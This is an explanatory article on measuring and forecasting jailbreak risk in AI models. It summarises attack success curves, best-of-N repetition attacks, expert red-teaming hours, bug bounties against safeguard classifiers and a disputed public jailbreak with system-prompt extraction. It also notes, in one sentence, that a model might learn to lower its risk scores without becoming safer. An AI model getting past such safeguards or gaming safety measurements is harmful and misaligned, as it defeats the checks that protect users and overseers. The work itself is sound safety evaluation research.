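|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
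| Model A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Both models have a final attack success rate of 80%, but the attacker succeeds much earlier against model A, and its RMJD is more than twice as high. The highest possible RMJD is 5, when the first strategy works on every request. The measure is "restricted" because it ignores everything after the budget runs out. Neither score would change if the last request failed against model B for another hundred strategies and succeeded against model A on the sixth.

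In the real experiment, the attacker eventually succeeded on about 85% of prompts against Qwen3-Next, 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human annotators checked 260 of the judge's decisions on whether a step had succeeded and found the judge highly accurate. The attacker made most of its progress with the first few strategies. Cutting the budget from ten strategies to five lowered the average score for completing harmful tasks by only 9.4%.

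Survival analysis also allows a fair comparison between conditions. Talokar and colleagues used a Cox model, which gives each request its own baseline hazard and multiplies it by a factor for the condition being tested:

h(s) = h₀(s) × e^(βx)

They used it to compare attacks in six languages with attacks in English, but x could also represent a new safeguard. The factor e^β is the hazard ratio, and a ratio of 0.5 would mean each strategy is half as likely to break through. For Qwen3-Next in Telugu, the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 0.74, so attacks worked less often than in English. For Gemini 3 Flash in Urdu, it ran from 1.18 to 2.08, so attacks worked more often. Five of the 18 intervals excluded 1, against about one expected by chance, so language mattered somewhat but in no consistent direction.

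Talokar and colleagues plot what they call discovery curves, which differ from the curves that software engineers fit. Dis(s) cannot exceed 100% because a request leaves the experiment after its first success, whereas a software curve keeps rising with each new vulnerability found. All the strategies also come from one automated method, so the experiment measures how well a known method works when the attacker can keep trying.

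### How success grows with the number of attempts

If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1%, this chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000.

Success on real benchmarks grows much more slowly. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tested an attack that repeats a request with random variations until one works. It measured the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests with at least one success in N attempts, and reported that a power law fitted many models well:

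−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Once most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share that have not. Under the formula, this share then shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the number of attempts doubles. With b = 0.5, quadrupling the attempts would halve it. The researchers used the fitted curve to forecast success rates from a tenth of the attempts.

The slow growth comes from mixing easy and hard requests, much as Böhme and Falk's fuzzing results came from mixing easy and hard bugs. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. This gives:

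ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

B is the beta function, and α and β are fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 99, the average chance per attempt is still 1%, and the formula simplifies to N/(99 + N). The success rate is then 50% after 100 attempts and 91% after 1,000. That leaves 9% of requests without a success, compared with practically none in the equal-difficulty calculation. From 100 samples, Feng and colleagues forecast success rates at 1,000 samples with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline method.

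The forecast depends on whether some requests can never succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and others rarely did. Many never succeeded in 100 attempts, and a single Beta curve could not fit both groups. The researchers added a share of requests whose chance of success is exactly zero, so their curve levels off below 100%, while the ordinary Beta curve eventually reaches it. After 100 failed attempts, researchers cannot tell whether a request's chance of success is zero or one in 10,000. Alhazmi and Malaiya had the same difficulty estimating the ceiling of a software discovery curve.

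The opposite can also happen, with success growing faster than a power law. In work for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived a formula that covers both cases. If Π_k is the chance of at least one success in k samples, then for large k:

1 − Π_k ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

The exponent ν is larger when few requests are close to unbreakable. On the safest requests in the set, the model gives a safe answer with probability e^(−μ) on each attempt. If the model is almost perfectly safe on some requests, μ is zero and attack failures decline slowly, as a power of k. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of producing a harmful answer, μ is positive and attack failures eventually decline exponentially.

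With C = 1 and ν = 0.5, for example, 10% of requests remain unsuccessful after 100 attempts if μ = 0, and 6% if μ = 0.005. After 1,000 attempts, the shares are 3.2% and 0.02%. A developer who tested only 100 attempts could easily miss the difference. Halder and colleagues found exponential growth when they used stronger attacks on smaller models such as Llama 3.2 (3B), but growth on a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack.

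*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both laws. In tests with 400 requests and small open models, Biroli found that the power law's exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. Biroli also argues that the exponential growth can come from the size of the benchmark. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once every other request has succeeded, the curve depends on that request alone and must be exponential.

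Biroli's model has five adjustable parameters. Fitted to up to 100 variations of each request, it predicted the share of requests still unsuccessful after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' formula was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. With stricter judging, a plain power law was off by as much as a factor of 20. But Biroli's model covers only random variations, and Halder and colleagues used attacks optimised by an algorithm, so the exponential growth they saw may still be real.

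All these curves depend on the judge, and the chance of a false success grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a request that the model always refuses has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed within 100 attempts. Biroli had people check a sample of answers from one model and found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an apparent success rate of 100% from repeating unchanged requests. The rate fell to 50% under a judge that examined the content of the answers, and to 42% in an informal manual review. It also reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

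In these growth laws, N counts how often an attacker uses a technique they already have, so the laws don't describe how techniques are discovered. A developer can quickly make the whole curve obsolete by blocking the technique, as OpenAI did when it cut the success rate of its best automated attack on GPT-5.6 from 10% to zero.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the best-known measurement of the expert time a jailbreak takes. It covers biological misuse and compares two models released six months apart. The table also includes the institute's later results on cyber misuse.

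| System | Domain | Expert effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Biology | 10 minutes | Applied a publicly known technique |
| Model released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | Developed a new universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Developed a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often a matter of hours | Found universal jailbreaks in every round |

UK AISI describes the change between the first two models as a 40-fold increase in effort, which combines two of the quantities above. It took ten minutes to find and apply an existing technique against the earlier model, and seven hours to invent a new one against the later model. The earlier model might also have lasted for hours if nobody had published the technique. The increase shows that the later model resisted known attacks, but not that inventing a new attack had become 40 times harder.

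A single waiting time is also weak evidence about the average. If new jailbreaks turned up at random at a constant rate, a wait of seven hours would be consistent with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. Expert work is probably more regular, since the team needs time to study any system, but the true average could still be several times higher or lower than seven hours. Davies called time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

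The time a jailbreak takes also varies greatly within one model. Davies said that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about five hours, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. Companies concentrate their safeguards on a few dangerous subjects. Jailbreaking recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and five hours. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven for the biology model don't show that GPT-5.5 was weaker, because the subjects differ. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks.

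Six hours is also only the extra time an experienced team needed on a new system, so a newcomer would need far longer. Davies's team had been attacking leading models for two years, and OpenAI says that many of its outside red-teamers build up techniques from one launch to the next. UK AISI's access to the safeguards shortens the time further. When the institute worked on OpenAI's biology protections, OpenAI could switch off selected safeguards so that the institute could test the others separately.

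The 1,000 hours from Fable 5's public bounty are not comparable to the six hours from one specialist team with inside access, because the bounty total is censored and combines the hours of many outsiders with varying skills.

### From the first jailbreak to the next

Most of these experiments end at the first success, which is where a software discovery curve begins. Topol and Talokar stopped testing each request after its first success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that attempts on each request in the Best-of-N data also ended at the first success or at a limit of 10,000. To draw a discovery curve, testers would have to keep testing and logging their hours after the first jailbreak.

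They would also need a rule for what counts as a new technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks came from combining public techniques, so some definitions would count them as only a handful of techniques. One workable rule is to count a jailbreak as new if the fix for the earlier ones does not stop it. This would roughly match software, where a patch for one vulnerability normally leaves the others open.

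UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.6 came close to such an experiment. In each round the institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The time to the next universal jailbreak in each round would show how long it took to find a technique that survived all previous fixes. If these times grew from round to round, the supply of such techniques might be running out, though the testers would also be learning, which shortens the times. The institute succeeded in every round, which suggests that the fixes had not come close to exhausting the supply. But the system card doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or the hours for each round, so outsiders can't fit a curve to the results.

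OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra separately against known and new jailbreak techniques. On a fixed set of jailbreak tests, the model withstood 97.3% of attacks seeking high-risk biological help, up from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models and systematic variations of established attacks produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. Despite these results, OpenAI's search for new techniques found, and OpenAI then worked to block, more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits.

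OpenAI published no count of these new jailbreaks. It estimated that one part of the automated testing used 200,000 hours on an A100 chip, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. This figure can't be compared with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6 to tell whether jailbreaks had come to take more effort. The safeguards section of the system card also has no figure from UK AISI for the hours needed to find a jailbreak.

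Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a message, but much of OpenAI's internal testing also used the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The outside teams may have failed because they had less access, spent less time, or faced strict criteria for success. The system card does not report how many hours they worked.

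## What testing that finds no jailbreak can prove

GPT-6 Astra's outside testers found no jailbreak, but nobody can work out how much that shows without knowing how many hours they spent. Fable 5's public bounty is easier to analyse because Anthropic reported that it lasted over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Dividing finds by hours gives a discovery rate of zero, but even Anthropic does not believe the true rate is zero.

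A test that finds no jailbreak still makes some discovery rates implausible. It is harder to use that result to estimate the residual risk, which is the chance that further use or attack will expose a flaw that testing missed.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that success in one hour doesn't depend on what happened in earlier hours. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If the rate were one per 100 hours, a 1,000-hour test would find none about once in 22,000 tries, so finding none practically rules that rate out. If the rate were one per 1,000 hours, the same test would find none 37% of the time, so finding none is only weak evidence against that rate.

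By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three because ln(20) is 2.996. If 1,000 hours of testing find no universal jailbreak, the 95% upper limit is 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. The rule also works for attempts, so the limit for the Fable 5 bounty, which included about 100,000 attempts, is 3 successes per 100,000 attempts.

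The limit does not predict how many jailbreaks outsiders will find. If they spend 12,000 hours on a model in its first week, as in the earlier invented example, an average of anywhere from zero to 36 universal jailbreaks would be consistent with the limit. The limit also falls slowly as testing continues. To show that the rate was below one per 12,000 hours, a developer would need 36,000 hours of testing that found none, about 18 years of full-time work for one person.

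The limit depends on which jailbreaks the developer counts. The same bounty produced two jailbreaks that each worked on only one task. Counting those two instead of none raises the 95% upper limit to 6.3 jailbreaks of any kind per 1,000 hours.

Safety engineers use similar arithmetic for ordinary software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes an annex to the international standard IEC 61508 that lists how many hours a program must run without failure to support a claimed level of reliability.

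### The chance of another clean stretch

A developer deciding whether to launch wants to know how likely the model is to go another m hours under attack without being jailbroken. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent probability for software that must almost never fail, such as flight controls. Their example was a program that had run for 1,000 hours without a failure.

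They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a description of what an observer believes before seeing the data. Their "ignorant" observer has a flat prior, in which every value of λ is equally plausible. After n clean hours, the observer weights each rate by e^(−λn), the chance that it would have produced the clean result. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the new belief about λ has the density n·e^(−λn). If the rate is λ, the chance of another m clean hours is e^(−λm). Averaging this chance over all possible rates gives:

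∫ n·e^(−λn) · e^(−λm) dλ = n/(n + m), with λ running from zero to infinity

After 1,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 1,000/2,000, or 50%. The chance of another 9,000 is 1,000/10,000, or 10%, and the chance of getting through the 12,000 hours of launch week is about 8%. Flight software can be required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no prior knowledge of the software would need to see a billion hours without such a failure before giving it a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

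The flat prior also gives the rule of three a more natural meaning. After 1,000 hours of testing with no jailbreak found, an observer who started with this prior is 95% sure that the discovery rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. It makes a rate between one and two jailbreaks per hour as plausible as a rate between zero and one. They also gave a formula for a more informed observer, whose prior is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b:

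chance of m more clean hours = [(b + n)/(b + n + m)]^a

Before the test, this observer expects an average rate of a/b, and a small a means the observer considers rates near zero quite plausible. Suppose a pessimist expected one jailbreak every ten hours (a = 2, b = 20). After 1,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, the pessimist gives the model a 25% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours without one and a 1% chance of lasting another 9,000. An optimist who expected one every 100 hours and took very low rates seriously (a = 0.5, b = 50) would give 72% and 32%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about three over the next 1,000 hours and about thirty over the next 9,000, because a forecast depends more on the forecaster's prior beliefs the further it reaches beyond the test.

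Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer must already believe to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the observer had to be 46% sure before the test that the program would run that long, so the test added only four percentage points.

The clean hours must also come from the system that the developer launches. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run without failures afterwards. If a developer retrains a classifier 900 hours into a 1,000-hour test, only the last 100 hours strictly count, and the rule-of-three limit rises to 30 per 1,000 hours. Most changes to safeguards probably make them stronger, so discarding the first 900 hours is too harsh, but the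 developer has no data on how much those hours should count.

### A worst case for hidden flaws

Testers often fix flaws as they find them, so they have no single failure-free period to analyse. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a limit that covers this case. The limit requires an estimate of N, the number of flaws at the start of testing.

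The derivation begins like Anderson's. After T hours of testing, a flaw that testers hit at a rate of λ per hour adds λe^(−λT) to the expected discovery rate. This is largest at λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), or about 0.37/T. Adding up N flaws gives:

discovery rate after T hours ≤ N/(eT)

If Fable 5 had ten hidden universal jailbreaks before its 1,000-hour test, the bound is 10/(2.718 × 1,000) per hour, which is about 3.7 per 1,000 hours, or one every 270 hours.

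This bound applies to the average over all the ways the test might have gone, and it ignores what the testers found. If all ten flaws had the worst possible rate of one per 1,000 hours, the testers would have found about six of them, with a one in 22,000 chance of finding none. After a clean test, the rule of three therefore gives a slightly lower limit than the bound for ten flaws. The bound is more useful when testers did find something. The invented red team that found five narrow jailbreaks in 300 hours can count all 300 hours when calculating the bound, provided its fixes worked. If the model started with ten narrow jailbreaks, the bound is one new find every 82 hours, compared with the team's latest rate of one every 120 hours.

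Six years later, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, extended the bound to the chance of surviving a further t hours. For a single flaw with the worst possible rate, it is:

R = 1 − t/(T + t) × [T/(T + t)]^(T/t)

For N flaws, the chance is R multiplied by itself N times. The table compares the calculations so far.

| Method, after 1,000 clean hours | Chance of another 1,000 clean hours | Chance of another 9,000 clean hours |
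|---|---|---|
| Constant rate at the rule-of-three limit | 5% | Practically zero |
| Flat prior | 50% | 10% |
| Worst case, one hidden flaw | 75% | 30% |
| Worst case, ten hidden flaws | 6% | Practically zero |

The row for one hidden flaw looks encouraging only because it assumes there is just one. An AI developer can't estimate the number of hidden flaws, N, from lines of code, as a software company can, and the tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention suggest that N can be large. With N = 100, the bound is 37 per 1,000 hours, and a 1,000-hour test that finds no jailbreak already gives a tighter bound on its own.

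Bishop and Bloomfield also assumed that people fix each flaw as soon as they find it. If a flaw turns up d times before a fix works, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). Fixes for jailbreaks are often partial. If the typical jailbreak turned up three times before a fix worked, the bound for ten hidden flaws would rise from 3.7 to 11 per 1,000 hours.

### Counting the kinds seen once

Good-Turing estimation needs neither a prior nor a guess at the number of flaws. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains it using Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine. Turing's colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953 to estimate how many animals belong to species a naturalist has not yet seen.

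Suppose that each attempt has a probability pᵢ of revealing flaw i, and that attempts are independent. The chance that the next attempt reveals a kind of flaw that the first n attempts missed is:

U = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The tester doesn't know any of the pᵢ, but can count f₁, the number of kinds that turned up exactly once. Its expected value is Σ n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is almost exactly n times U. Therefore:

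U ≈ f₁/n

If a test finds many kinds of jailbreak only once each, there are probably other rare kinds that it missed. Suppose each of the two narrow jailbreaks from the Fable 5 bounty turned up only once in the 100,000 attempts. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is then about 2 in 100,000. At the bounty's pace of roughly 100 attempts an hour, that means about one new narrow jailbreak every 500 hours. Because this estimate is based on only two finds, the true rate could be nearly four times higher or eight times lower.

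For universal jailbreaks f₁ is zero, so the formula gives an uninformative rate of zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this problem for software by counting kinds of program behaviour as well as flaws. Each input makes a program follow a path through its code, which a fuzzer can record. A new flaw is one kind of new behaviour, so the chance of seeing a new flaw is at most the chance of seeing any new behaviour. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs without a crash, and 50 paths have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most about 50 in a million.

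Böhme tested the estimates with more than eight months of fuzzing on six open-source programs. The estimates' bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew.

The limit can be much too high. One input may run through hundreds of pieces of code that no earlier input reached, and the formula counts each piece as a separate rare kind. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary program in which the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used branch. The estimated rate of new discoveries jumps from 0.04 to 10.2 per input, which is useless as a limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. The paper instead counts the inputs that reach at least one rare piece of code, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, the median error of its estimator was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

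To try this on jailbreaks, a developer would have to log details of each failed attempt, such as which safeguard stopped it and how far the model had got. If new patterns of failure kept appearing after 1,000 hours, the testers would still be exploring, and the clean result would deserve less trust. The numerical limit would probably be very loose, because most new patterns of failure have nothing to do with a jailbreak.

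### Forecasting from near misses

The calculations for clean tests so far treat every refused request alike, although some would succeed if the attacker kept repeating them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes into account how close each request came to succeeding. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

They took requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability p that each request would draw out a particular harmful answer. Nearly all of these probabilities were tiny. The largest ones matter most after launch, and Jones and colleagues found that they grow in a regular way as the number of requests rises. They converted each probability into a score:

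ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, gives reasons to expect this for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to the number of requests expected after launch.

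Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of success (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line means that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The forecast is 10^−2.7, or about one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 requests, and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. The developer can therefore predict that someone will soon get a harmful answer, even if the test produced none.

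When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all test sizes from 100 to 1,000 requests. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a more realistic experiment, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed on more than half of tries 75% of the time.

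In these experiments, the same automated generator produced the requests for both the test and the simulated launch. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

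Schwarzer and Niekum traced part of the forecast error to rare kinds of input. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a forbidden request, a test of a million prompts will almost certainly miss such prompts, but a launch with ten billion will include about a hundred of them. Near misses on ordinary prompts don't help detect them. In another experiment, users tried to make a model reveal a password. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the later prompts from the other types, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

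Training the model until the forecast became accurate cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and also lowered the worst-case risk. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model has. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model might learn to lower its scores without becoming safer.

Measuring the tiny probabilities takes a lot of computation, and other work in 2026 has reduced the amount needed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first asked five small models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama 3.1 (8B) gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the questions when it chose its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them in 10,000 tries.

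Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They collect answers from a less safe version of the model, then correct for how much more likely that version was than the original to give each answer. If half of its answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times more likely than it would be from the original, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

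They also forecast the worst case among unseen questions, and the forecasts matched the actual results well. That test was fairly easy, because the questions were 25 rewordings of each of 309 originals, split at random, so almost every original had versions in both halves. The method also needs the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers don't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models that testers can only query, and applies it to answers that use excessive computing resources.

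### When attackers adapt

Every method here assumes that attacks after launch are like those the testers tried. The rule of three and n/(n + m) assume a single constant rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's model allows a different rate for each flaw, and Good-Turing estimation allows a different probability for each kind, but these rates and probabilities must stay fixed. The method of Jones and colleagues requires later requests to resemble the ones in the test.

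A change in the mix of attempts is easy to correct for if the developer knows the new mix. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* shows how to adjust the upper limit for ordinary software. For a simple version with jailbreaks, suppose bounty hunters spent 900 hours on single messages and 100 hours on long tasks in which the model uses software tools, while attackers after launch split their time equally between the two. Even if long tasks yielded 3 jailbreaks per 100 hours and single messages yielded none, the test would have found no jailbreak 5% of the time. Half of the attackers' hours go to long tasks, so the upper limit for all their hours is 15 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, five times the 3 per 1,000 given by the ordinary rule of three.

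A test that finds no jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it looks if the testers copied one another. If they spent most of the 1,000 hours retrying the same public techniques, the test might be equivalent to only 300 hours of independent testing. The upper limit on the discovery rate would then be 10 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours.

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts are harder to account for, and the best evidence on them comes from fuzzing. Greybox fuzzers, the most widely used kind, keep the inputs that reach new code and build on them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers. As a greybox fuzzer learns, its chance of hitting a particular error rises, so early attempts that find nothing are weaker evidence than the estimators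 assume. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

People who attack AI models learn in a similar way, from the model's refusals and from each other's published jailbreaks. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the residual-risk estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. A popular model's attackers collectively exceed that limit because they have far more time than the tester, and some will have newer techniques.

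If an hour of attack after launch is as productive as c hours of testing, the chance of surviving m hours changes from n/(n + m) to n/(n + cm). After 1,000 clean hours of testing, the chance of surviving another 9,000 hours is 10% if c is 1. It falls to about 1% if attackers share their discoveries and so get ten times as much from each hour as the testers did. It rises to 53% if the attackers are mostly novices and are a tenth as productive as the testers. A clean test contains no information about c, so to estimate it a developer would have to compare tests of earlier models with what outsiders found after those models were launched.

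## The record of jailbreaks found after models were launched

Comparing the results of testing with what outsiders found later requires the number of jailbreaks found and the hours spent looking for them, both during testing and afterward. Anthropic published all four figures for an experiment it ran in 2024 and 2025. For the models that companies have launched since, the testing records are often fairly detailed, but the public record of later jailbreaks consists of dates, press reports and claims that the developer disputes.

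### The Constitutional Classifiers experiment

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that an AI model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow the same approach, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In 2024, Anthropic invited hackers to attack a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers in a closed bounty. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak, which the bounty defined as one technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions.

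In February 2025 Anthropic put a newer version online for about a week and let anyone try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

The closed bounty's clean result was consistent with a break in the public week. After 3,000 hours without a find, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 3.7 would be expected in another 3,700 hours. An observer with a flat prior on the rate would have put the chance of a break in the public week at 3,700/6,700, or 55%.

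The pair also gives a first look at c, the number of testing hours that one hour of public attack is worth. The public week amounts to 3,700c testing hours. The two stages together produced one universal jailbreak, and the chance that it would turn up in the public stage is:

3,700c / (3,000 + 3,700c)

This is 11% if c is 0.1, 55% if c is 1 and 93% if c is 10. The actual result would be unsurprising in all three cases, so we can't tell even from the best-documented pair whether the public was a tenth as productive as the invited hackers or ten times as productive.

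The number of hours spent per day did change, from about 50 for the invited hackers combined to about 530 for the public. With c at exactly 1, the public would still find jailbreaks in about a tenth as many days, which is one reason why dates without hours are such a poor measure of a model's strength.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic made the newer version less strict before the public saw it. That change would account for part of any difference between the stages, whatever the attackers' skill. The newer version was also a demonstration, so its attackers had no reason to keep a jailbreak secret for later use on a product.

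### What testers found in Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to a few trusted organisations without the cyber safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

In the system card, Anthropic predicted that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top red-team experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect. It based this prediction on evidence from several groups.

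| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, then partial success on multi-step tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one approach, about five on another | One browser exploit, several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
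| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks |

The 1,000 hours that Anthropic quoted at launch thus came from people attacking a different model. Anthropic thought the two models' safeguards were similar but not identical, because one part reads the model's internal activity and must be trained separately for each model. Unlike real attackers, bounty participants also couldn't automate heavily, since they had no programming interface, or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic did not see the 5% that the attacker still completed on Fable 5 as a serious weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

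UK AISI's result looks the most worrying. Its team needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, it had extended the approach to multi-step tasks in which the model uses software tools, and the model sometimes completed several malicious steps. The team could not reliably complete a long task, and it was still testing when the model launched. It warned that the time spent does not measure Fable 5's relative strength, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. The two days are therefore not comparable to the six hours UK AISI needed for GPT-5.5.

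The time to the first universal jailbreak also depends on how "universal" is defined. Under OpenAI's looser rule for GPT-5.6, which required only several test examples, UK AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 might have qualified within hours. Anthropic reserves the term for techniques that unblock most or all cyber tasks, and in its launch announcement it claimed only that outside organisations had so far found no universal jailbreak on long tasks.

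A careful reader of this record on June 9 should have expected narrow jailbreaks to be found almost at once and a universal one to take a skilled team longer, perhaps a week or more of steady work.

### Three and a half days in June

The first public claim of a jailbreak came shortly after launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, said they had got the model to give useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny posted screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported a breach in under 48 hours.

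Anthropic disputed the reported jailbreak. The company told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, presumably because Opus 4.8 had answered those requests. It said the rest contained only general information available in public sources, and that Pliny had worn down the model's conversational refusals but had not got past the classifiers. It also searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had used a bypass to produce dangerous content.

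The claim remains unconfirmed because only the company whose safeguards were in question has checked it in detail. The dispute is also partly about what to count. Refusal training is a safeguard, so a tally that treats all safeguards alike would include Pliny's find if the outputs were genuine, but Anthropic's tally leaves it out.

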